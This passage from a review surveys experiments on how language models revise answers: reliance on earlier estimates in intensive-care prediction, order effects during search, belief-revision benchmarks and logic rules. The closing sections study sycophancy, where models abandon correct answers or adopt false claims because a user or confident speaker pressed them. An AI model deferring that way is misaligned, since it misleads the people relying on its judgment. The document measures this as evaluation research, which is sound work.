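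The average error also rose in the seven other models, which have 4 to 32 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and MedGemma families. In each of the eight models, between 53% and 60% of the estimates whose accuracy changed got worse. Qwen 3 8B was at the top of that range, so the headline figures describe the most affected model. Larger models did better in the Qwen and Mistral families but not in MedGemma.

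Over-reliance on the earlier judgment may not fully explain the result, because estimates made with that judgment included were also 9.5 points higher on average. More than half of the later assessments came from patients who would not need ventilation in the next 24 hours, so raising every estimate would increase the error on most cases and reduce it only on the rest. Absolute error, the measure behind these figures, also favours extreme answers. If the chance of ventilation is 30%, an estimate of 30% has an expected error of 0.42, while an estimate of zero has an expected error of 0.30. The Brier score, which favours estimates that match the true probability, changed only from 0.281 to 0.284 over all assessments.

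Both scores are worse than the 0.25 that a program would get by always answering 0.5. The model was barely better than chance at identifying which patients would need ventilation. It ranked a patient who would need it above a patient who wouldn't in only about 54% of comparisons. It is therefore a poor guide to how a competent predictor would use its own earlier estimates.

A separate experiment is more convincing because it changed only the previous estimate. Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's current data fixed, replaced the previous estimate with a made-up value of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and left the rest of the earlier assessment blank. Going from 10% to 90% raised Qwen 3 8B's new estimate by 26.2 points on average, and by 24.5 points for the blood-pressure drugs.

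### Worsening and improving patients

Zeng and Zhang also did the reverse, keeping the earlier assessment fixed and changing the new breathing measurements. The largest changes were 14 breaths a minute in breathing rate, 7 percentage points in oxygen saturation and 4 litres a minute in oxygen supply, with the resulting values kept within physical limits.

| Strength of new evidence | Rise after worsening | Fall after improvement | Difference after adjusting for room to move |
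|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 points | 11.7 points | −0.03 |
| Moderate | 30.9 points | 18.7 points | +0.06 |
| Strong | 45.2 points | 25.6 points | +0.16 |

Qwen 3 8B usually revised its estimate in the right direction, and by more when the evidence was stronger. It did not revise its estimate when told that there were no new measurements, and barely did so when the prompt repeated the old ones. But evidence of worsening changed its estimate more than evidence of improvement did. An estimate of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20, and the last column adjusts for this. It divides each rise by the distance from the old estimate to 100% and each fall by the distance to 0%, then takes the difference. After this adjustment, subtle improvement had slightly more influence than subtle worsening, and the stronger response to worsening remained only for moderate and strong evidence.

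The adjustment gives even a perfect reasoner a nonzero score. Starting from 0.70, a result with a likelihood ratio of 3 justifies a rise to 0.875, and an equally strong result in the other direction justifies a fall to 0.4375. The rise covers 58% of the distance to 1 and the fall covers 38% of the distance to 0, so correct updating would be scored as a stronger response to worsening. Below 0.50, the distortion is reversed. Since the asymmetry under strong evidence was largest among patients with the lowest previous estimates, this distortion can't explain all of it. Measuring changes in log-odds would have avoided the problem.

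The two kinds of evidence may not have been equally strong, either. A patient with an oxygen saturation of 97% can lose seven points but gain only three, and a seven-point fall may raise concern more than a seven-point rise would lower it. Without likelihoods for these measurements, nobody can tell how much of the asymmetry was a mistake.

A model that raises its estimates more readily than it lowers them will appear to over-rely on early evidence when the bad news comes first, but not when the good news does. A tester who only tries sequences that begin with bad news could mistake this asymmetry for primacy.

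### Prompts and a filter

Two changes to the instructions did not solve the problem. One told Qwen 3 8B to assess the current data before considering its earlier judgment. The other warned that the earlier judgment might be wrong, outdated or overconfident. Both reduced the pull towards the old estimate by just over one percentage point. The instruction to assess the data first had no significant effect on the error. With the warning, the share of assessments that the earlier judgment made worse rose by 4 percentage points.

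Zeng and Zhang then tried a filter, which needs no further training and no knowledge of the outcome. It works as follows:

1. Get one estimate with the earlier judgment and one without it.
2. Check whether seven breathing measurements, such as oxygen saturation and blood acidity, have each clearly worsened, clearly improved or stayed about the same.
3. Subtract the number that improved from the number that worsened.
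4. Use the estimate that includes the earlier judgment only if this total is at least two in either direction and agrees with the direction in which the judgment moved the estimate. Otherwise, use the estimate without it.

When the earlier judgment changed an estimate, it made the estimate worse 60.4% of the time without the filter and 46.9% of the time with it. Selecting the same number of changes at random left the share at about 60%, so the filter did pick out better ones. But the filter used the earlier judgment in only 5.6% of assessments. For this model and task, always hiding the earlier judgment was simpler and gave an average error at least as low.

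### When a supplied prior deserves weight

A model that ignored every earlier estimate would also be making a mistake. Suppose an earlier estimate sums up facts that are missing from the current prompt, and the new evidence favours neither answer. The model should then repeat the estimate, so changing the estimate from 10% to 90% should move the answer by 80 percentage points. But if the estimate rests only on facts that are still in the prompt, changing it should not move the answer, because counting the estimate would use the same evidence twice.

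Qwen 3 8B's shift of 26 points falls between these cases, as if the model gave the supplied number about a third of the weight. The number deserved very little weight in the intensive-care test, because the prompt already summarised the previous 24 hours of measurements and no assessment took place more than 24 hours after admission. The summary therefore covered nearly all the evidence behind a genuine earlier estimate, except for some detail about how the measurements had changed over time.

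Averaging can also justify some pull towards an earlier estimate. If two estimates from the same facts contain separate random errors, their average is usually more accurate than either alone. But this applies only if the earlier estimate is informative, and Qwen 3 8B's estimates were barely informative.

A tester can check whether a model makes these distinctions by giving it the same number with three different descriptions of its source: the rate among similar patients, an estimate made from the facts listed later in the prompt, or an estimate from a doctor who also examined the patient. The rate among similar patients is a proper prior and should count in full. The estimate from the listed facts should count for little or nothing, and the doctor's estimate for something in between. A model that shifts its answer by the same amount each time is ignoring where the number came from. The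 comparison would also show whether a model gives special weight to its own estimates. The intensive-care experiment could not show this because it always presented the number as the model's own.

### Early evidence during a search

When a model searches for its own evidence, what it sees first can also affect what it looks at next. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied this with questions about invented people and events, such as who directed a fictional symposium in 2003. The first page of search results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. Only the order of the two documents supporting an answer changed. The model could search or open a document up to three times in total before answering.

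For comparison, a second version gave the model five documents in full, so it didn't have to search. Three supported the right answer and two supported the wrong one, and the document placed first could be of either kind. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model gave the wrong answer when a document supporting it came first. The last column shows the share of search runs in which the model declined to choose.

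| Model | During search | All evidence supplied | Declined to choose during search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | +34.5 | +7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
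| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

All nine effects in the search column are statistically significant, but only Qwen3-Next's effect is significant in the other version. A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, gave too many empty responses during the search for its result to be reliable.

The models went wrong in different ways. In wrong-first runs, Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 cases where it opened the document supporting the right one, but it did in 43% of the cases where it left that document closed. It seems to have stopped searching too soon. MiniMax M2.5 often gave the wrong answer even after reading the opposing evidence, in 66% of the 181 runs where it opened the right document.

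Xiao and Yu do not treat the two versions as equally difficult. A model that reads one document for each side during the search has no good reason to prefer either answer, so order may act as a tie-breaker. When the model sees all five documents, three support the right answer and two support the wrong one. Declining to choose might be the best response to the balanced evidence, and the models that often declined had fewer chances to show an order effect.

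The measure also counts only wrong answers, which were rare when all the evidence was supplied. In that condition, GPT-5.6 Luna was right in 141 of 200 cases when a right document came first and in 125 when a wrong one did, and it declined to choose in most of the rest. The corresponding counts of right answers for GLM-5 were 73 and 60. These differences could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to conclude that order had no effect. A fairer comparison would supply the full text of the same two opposed documents in both versions.

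Xiao and Yu also tested whether models persist with earlier work that isn't succeeding. They gave models a record of ten search steps that led to a dead end, then measured how often the models switched to a productive line of search. Compared with an equally long record of irrelevant steps, the dead-end record reduced switching by 63.5 points in Qwen3-Next and by 4 to 17 points in seven other models, but had no effect in MiniMax M2.5. Whether the record was described as the model's own work or a previous assistant's made no detectable difference in any of the ten models. Ownership apparently doesn't matter for a record of searches, although it did matter for answers in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues.

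An early suggestion can also keep a model from finding opposing evidence. When the user proposed a wrong answer and asked GPT-5.6 Luna to check it, the model found a document supporting the right answer in 20.5% of runs, compared with 76% when the user proposed nothing. Its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. The search tool matched words, so including the suggested name in a query would have favoured documents about that person. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Asking the models to state their own hypothesis before searching also had little effect, although with invented names they had almost nothing to base one on.

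## Testing when an answer should change and when it should stay

Tests for over-reliance on early evidence often end with a fact that should overturn the model's answer. If every sequence ends that way, a model can get a perfect score by dropping its answer whenever something new arrives. A balanced test also includes messages that should not change the answer.

Suppose the evidence so far gives a probability of 0.90 that a water sample came from the northern of two rivers. The next message could be any of these:

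- Overturning evidence, such as a result 64 times as probable for the southern river. The justified belief in the northern river falls to 0.12.
- Supporting evidence, such as a result four times as probable for the northern river. The belief rises to 0.97.
- Irrelevant text, such as the colour of the sample bottle. The belief stays at 0.90.
- A bare contrary opinion, such as "I think it was the southern river", with no reasons.

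A bare opinion is usually weak evidence. If a model is 0.90 confident in an answer and someone who is right about such questions 60% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 0.86, which leaves the answer unchanged. A model that started at only 0.55 should switch, so a tester should try bare opinions only on answers with strong support.

The table shows the percentage of answers that each of three invented models got right. In the last column, the overturning cases make up half the score, and the other three kinds together make up the other half.

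| Model | Overturning | Supporting | Irrelevant | Contrary opinion | Average of all four | Half change, half stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always changes | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Never changes | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Believes whatever it last heard | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 83 |

The model that always changes its answer would score 100% on a test with only reversals. Averaging the scores for all four kinds favours the model that never changes, because the answer should stay the same in three of them. Giving equal weight to cases where the answer should change and cases where it should stay gives both models 50%, but it still gives 83% to a model that anyone can talk out of a right answer. A tester should therefore report a separate score for each of the four kinds.

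### Belief-R

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) reported an early version of this trade-off in *Belief Revision*. Their dataset, Belief-R, adapts a psychology experiment. In one example, the model reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late. It then reads one of two versions of a third statement. In the first, she will study late if the library stays open. A closed library would stop her, so the expected answer becomes "she may or may not". In the second, she will study late if she has textbooks to read. This only adds another reason to study late, so the conclusion should stand.

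The answer should change in 1,074 questions and stay the same in 670, and the main score averages a model's accuracy on the two groups. None of about 30 models scored much above 50%, including larger ones such as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. A model would also score 50% by always changing its answer or never changing it. Most of the smaller models almost never changed their answers. Among models that did, those that were more accurate when the answer should change were usually less accurate when it should stay the same. Prompting models to reason step by step made little difference.

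Some of the unchanged answers may be logically correct. The task is to say what must follow if the statements are true, and taken literally, the first two statements still guarantee that she will study late. The expected answers, however, are based on how people understood the third statement. Five annotators judged each question, and the researchers kept only the questions on which at least four agreed.

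### When a reason disappears

Newer tests use changes with a clearer logical effect. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) makes one small edit to the premises of a logic puzzle. The edit adds support for the answer, adds a fact that defeats it, removes its support, or adds something irrelevant. When Qwen 3 4B had first answered correctly and the edit should have changed its answer, it kept the old answer 60% of the time. It never changed an answer unnecessarily. For Phi-4-mini, the rates of these two errors were 20% and 10%. The test used only 20 puzzles per model, so one or two different answers would shift these percentages noticeably.

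A larger experiment found the opposite fault, with models often abandoning answers they should have kept. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) had ten open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters choose among three candidates. The rule was to pick the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. The models' first choices were all correct. After the researchers withdrew the priority, the models switched to the candidate with the highest score 93.1% of the time when that was a different candidate, but kept their answer only 46.7% of the time when it was the original one. A test that included only cases where the answer should change would have missed this fault.

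The models seem to have treated the loss of one reason for a candidate as a reason against it. In some explanations, they compared only the other two candidates. Having the models write a brief explanation before answering raised the score from 46.7% to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence helped less, raising scores by an average of 3.2 percentage points across four tasks in five of the models. Training on the candidate task raised accuracy on its "stay" cases by 44.5 points, but by only 2 to 6 points on the other three tasks.

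The same model can change its answers too readily in one task and too rarely in another. Qwen 3 4B switched correctly in every candidate case that required a change, but kept only 29.2% of the answers that should have stayed the same. On puzzles from ProofWriter, which Dhanda also used, it changed correctly only 15.4% of the time. The difference between the two studies therefore comes at least partly from the tasks.

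### BeliefTrack

Both of those tests measure a single revision. BeliefTrack, a benchmark that Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, tests the model over several turns. In its rule discovery task, the model gets a list of possible rules about three numbers, one of which is the hidden rule. Each turn provides three numbers and states whether they fit the hidden rule. The model must list every rule that is still possible. A program derives the correct list by checking each rule against all the evidence currently in force and keeping the rules that match every recorded result.

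The next table shows an invented example with four possible rules: the numbers rise, their sum is above 10, their product is positive, or the largest and smallest differ by at most 5.

| Turn | Message | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 6 fits | All four |
| 2 | 1, 2, 9 does not fit | Differ by at most 5 |
| 3 | 7, 5, 6 fits | Differ by at most 5 |
| 4 | Correction: 1, 2, 9 does fit | Sum above 10, product positive |
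| 5 | 8, 1, 4 fits. "I am certain that the numbers rise." | Sum above 10, product positive |

The model should keep its list at turn 3, restore two discarded rules at turn 4, and ignore the opinion offered at turn 5. However confident the speaker is at turn 5, the evidence has already ruled out rising numbers.

The circuit diagnosis task works the same way with electrical faults. The prompt describes the readings each fault would produce, and each turn reports whether a current or voltage is zero or positive. A positive current in the main wire, for example, rules out a dead battery and a switch stuck open.

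Xu and colleagues count three errors. A stay error is a wrong list after evidence that should change nothing. An update error is a wrong list after a correction. A noise error occurs when the model gives the right list without added remarks but a wrong one with them. These remarks praise a wrong candidate, assert it confidently, or press the model to decide quickly. The table gives the percentage of sequences with each error, in that order.

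| Model | Rule discovery | Circuit diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99 / 98 / 97 | 99 / 98 / 97 |
| With written instructions | 79 / 80 / 95 | 48 / 88 / 92 |
| Trained on rules | 0 / 2 / 20 | 6 / 28 / 35 |
| Trained on circuits | 42 / 74 / 57 | 0 / 0 / 20 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 47 / 60 / 84 | 43 / 63 / 95 |
| With written instructions | 49 / 69 / 81 | 47 / 63 / 81 |
| Trained on rules | 6 / 8 / 19 | 20 / 21 / 35 |
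| Trained on circuits | 31 / 34 / 42 | 12 / 16 / 16 |

These rates are high partly because of the scoring. The researchers ran each sequence three times and counted it as a failure if any run failed. If runs fail independently, a 19% failure rate per run would produce the 47% for Qwen 3.5 9B. The definitions also don't require the model to have been right beforehand. A model that gave the wrong list at turn 2 and repeated it at turn 3 would "fail to stay", even though its answer didn't change.

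The training remedy was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. The reward was the number of candidates in both the model's list and the right list, divided by the number in at least one of them. At turn 4 above, naming only "sum above 10" would earn one half. An all-or-nothing reward worked less well. Qwen 2.5 7B trained on rules had an average error rate of 24.9% over the six measures with that reward, and 15.2% with the reward that gave partial credit.

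Training on one task also reduced errors on the other, and it reduced errors from noise even though the training sequences contained no noise. These results are better evidence of a general skill than the gains within each task, though the noise figures for Qwen 3.5 9B come from only 43 sequences per task. Written instructions made Qwen 3.5 9B worse on four of the six measures. Without training, the models made more errors when redundant turns accumulated or when a correction came long after the mistake. Confident assertions were the most harmful type of remark.

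Larger models also have this problem. In a pilot with 135 noisy rule discovery examples, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus had error rates between 20.0% and 46.7%.

### AGM-Bench and the rules of rational revision

Logicians have their own standards for which beliefs should change and which should stay. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published one set, the AGM theory, in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, it and its descendants still form the core of belief revision theory. In the AGM theory, a person either accepts a statement or does not, without assigning it a probability. *AGM-Bench* tests language models against six of the theory's rules. In the examples below, someone believes that a meeting is on Monday and in the library.

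| Rule | In plain words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Accept the new information. | Told that the meeting is on Tuesday, believe that it is on Tuesday. |
| Consistency | Avoid contradictory beliefs, unless the new information contradicts itself. | Stop believing that it is on Monday. |
| Inclusion | Add only what follows from the old beliefs and the new information together. | Told that it starts at ten, don't conclude that Ana will be there. |
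| Vacuity | If the new information contradicts nothing, keep every old belief. | Told that it starts at ten, still believe that it is on Monday. |
| Extensionality | Treat equivalent statements alike. | "Everyone is coming" and "nobody will be absent" have the same effect. |
| Preservation | Keep beliefs that the new information does not affect. | Told that it is on Tuesday, still believe that it is in the library. |

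*Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) gives Preservation as another name for Vacuity, while AGM-Bench lists them separately and uses Preservation to mean that unrelated beliefs stay the same. The benchmark also includes the Darwiche–Pearl rules for repeated revision. Under one of these rules, someone who hears that a meeting is in the afternoon and then that it is at 3 p.m. should end up with the same beliefs as someone who heard only the second statement.

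Seven models worked through 2,400 artificial scenarios. All usually satisfied Success and Consistency but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. They accepted the new fact but also changed beliefs that it gave them no reason to change, much as the models in the candidate task did. Over repeated revisions, they both kept retracted information and dropped unaffected beliefs. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on a single revision, but their performance fell faster over several revisions than that of ordinary chat models.

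*Belief Revision and Rational Inference* notes that specialists don't fully agree about whether a rational person must obey all these rules. The main objection is to Success, which requires a person to accept any new information. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes alternative theories that relax this rule and allow a person to reject new information. A model that obeyed Success after a user's unsupported remark would fail BeliefTrack's noise test. The rule is reasonable only if the tester has said that the new information is true.

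The theory also has gaps. As *From Doyle to AGM* explains, it does not record which beliefs rest on which others, which someone needs to know when a reason disappears. The original rules also place few limits on how earlier revisions should affect later ones. Camargo (2026) defends the theory in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, arguing that real-life counterexamples don't invalidate it, because it describes ideally rational revision.

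But even ideal reasoners can break Vacuity if they accept a statement only when it is probable enough. Suppose someone accepts that the chips come from the mostly red bag whenever the probability of that is at least 0.90. When red is three chips ahead, the probability is 0.927, so they accept it. A blue chip then lowers the probability to 0.845, and they should become undecided. But Vacuity requires them to go on accepting it, because a blue chip does not contradict the mostly red bag. The rules are better suited to puzzles in which facts settle the answer than to tests with inconclusive evidence.

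### DERELAB and confirmation bias

Many everyday conclusions hold only if there is no exception. For example, a bird can presumably fly, unless it is a penguin. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests models on such conclusions. A program writes conversations about invented things such as "Kitylu", so that outside knowledge doesn't help. In default reasoning, a general rule applies unless the conversation supplies an exception. In inheritance reasoning, members of a group share its properties unless something blocks them. The program computes the correct answer (yes, no or unknown) after every turn.

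Psychologists use the term confirmation bias for the tendency to accept evidence that fits a belief and resist evidence against it. Sadhu and colleagues measured it on turns where the model's previous answer was yes:

bias gap = accuracy after supporting evidence − accuracy after defeating evidence

A model that is right 95% of the time after supporting evidence and 35% after defeating evidence has a gap of 0.60. The table gives the gaps for nine models, one of which ran both with and without reasoning.

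| Model | Default reasoning | Inheritance reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 3 32B, no reasoning | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 4 26B | −0.01 | 0.31 |

Sadhu and colleagues report a statistically significant bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. For one of the 17, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning enabled and tested on default reasoning, the gap is only 0.008, which is too small to matter. The other 16 gaps are at least 0.08.

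"Confirmation bias" may be too specific a name for this gap. Supporting evidence leaves the right answer at yes, while defeating evidence requires a change, so the gap is accuracy when the answer should stay minus accuracy when it should change. A model that never changed its answer, or one that always said yes, would have a gap of 1 even if it ignored the evidence. Because the models could see their earlier answers, a tendency to repeat them may also have contributed. To isolate confirmation bias, a tester could record probabilities and compare the revisions after supporting and opposing evidence of equal weight, starting from both yes and no.

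Even so, GPT-5.1 was right after only 3.5% of the defeating updates in default reasoning, which should have made it change its answer. It was much better at ignoring irrelevant facts. In one of the inheritance tasks, they made it change its answer wrongly less than 1% of the time, compared with more than a third of the time for Llama 3.1 8B.

Some models appeared to recognize how an update affected a conclusion without revising the conclusion correctly. After each update in default reasoning, the researchers asked whether it had strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly answered "weakened" for 95.4% of the defeating updates but gave the right conclusion after only 20.3%. These two answers don't necessarily contradict each other. In DERELAB such an update defeats the conclusion, but in ordinary English a weakened conclusion can still be the best one. When the researchers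 asked about the update's effect before asking for the conclusion, the gap for Gemma 4 26B rose from −0.01 to 0.26.

### Wrong suggestions in diagnosis

In real conversations, a message asking a model to change its answer often comes from a user with their own idea. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on two sets of medical exam questions and a set of published cases. The model first chose between the right answer and a wrong one. Each later turn offered another wrong answer and asked the model to stick or switch. The table compares the model's accuracy when it saw all the options at once with how often it still had the right answer at the end.

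| Model | MedQA exam questions | Published cases | MedMCQA exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 → 89.8 | 78.5 → 76.2 | 84.0 → 81.5 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 → 80.0 | 69.2 → 52.5 | 81.0 → 70.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.4 → 70.8 | 61.3 → 60.2 | 68.8 → 63.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 → 56.3 | 67.2 → 37.8 | 73.8 → 56.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2 → 5.9 | 60.7 → 12.8 | 70.3 → 13.4 |

The average losses across all 17 models were between 13.5 and 17.3 percentage points. Small errors add up in this design because a single wrong switch ends the case. A model that makes the right choice 95% of the time would get three independent choices all right only 86% of the time.

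The largest losses may come from a failure to handle the question format at all, rather than from persuasion. Qwen 3 8B, 14B and 32B all finished with about 6% on MedQA and 13% on the other two sets, close to what flipping a coin at every turn would give (6.25% over four turns and 12.5% over three). Without these three models, the average loss on MedQA falls from 16.4 to less than 8 points.

Guo and colleagues also removed the right answer from the options, which made "none of the above" the correct first response. They then suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. GPT-5.2 accepted the right answer in 89 to 93% of cases and the wrong one in 4 to 21%, depending on the question set. GPT-4o accepted the right answer about as often but the wrong one in 15 to 53% of cases. Qwen 3 32B accepted each about half the time. A test with only wrong suggestions would not have distinguished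 a model that recognises a good suggestion from one that rejects every suggestion.

### Deference or updating on evidence

A model defers when it gives a claim more weight than the speaker's reliability and reasons justify. Guo and colleagues attribute much of the switching between diagnoses to a tendency to agree with the user. But they only prompted the model to consider another diagnosis, without saying that the user believed it, so a model might have switched because it made a mistake when comparing the two.

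To distinguish responding to evidence from deferring to the user, a test must present the same content from different speakers. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses three follow-up messages: a user's unsupported wrong answer, a reference note containing real evidence, and the same note presented as the user's own view. A model that updates on evidence should resist the unsupported answer and respond to the note, whoever presents it.

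In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) varied who made a claim to Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models followed a false claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference, so a wish to please the user explains little of the effect. More likely, the models give too much weight to claims in general.

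Resistance to users can therefore be a drawback if the model also resists credible sources. Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Half of these suggestions were right and half were wrong, so neither model's figures are clearly better. Separate rates for right and wrong suggestions would show which model was better at telling them apart.

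Even an objection with no content can be useful, because it may prompt a model to check its work. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told four small models that their answer did not seem right and asked if they were sure. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of those that the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

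Counting only the right answers that Qwen 3 4B abandoned would have favored shorter replies, although its accuracy rose only with longer ones. The model started with 66.0% of its answers right. When it could use up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per reply, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With only 96 tokens, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a change within the margin of error.
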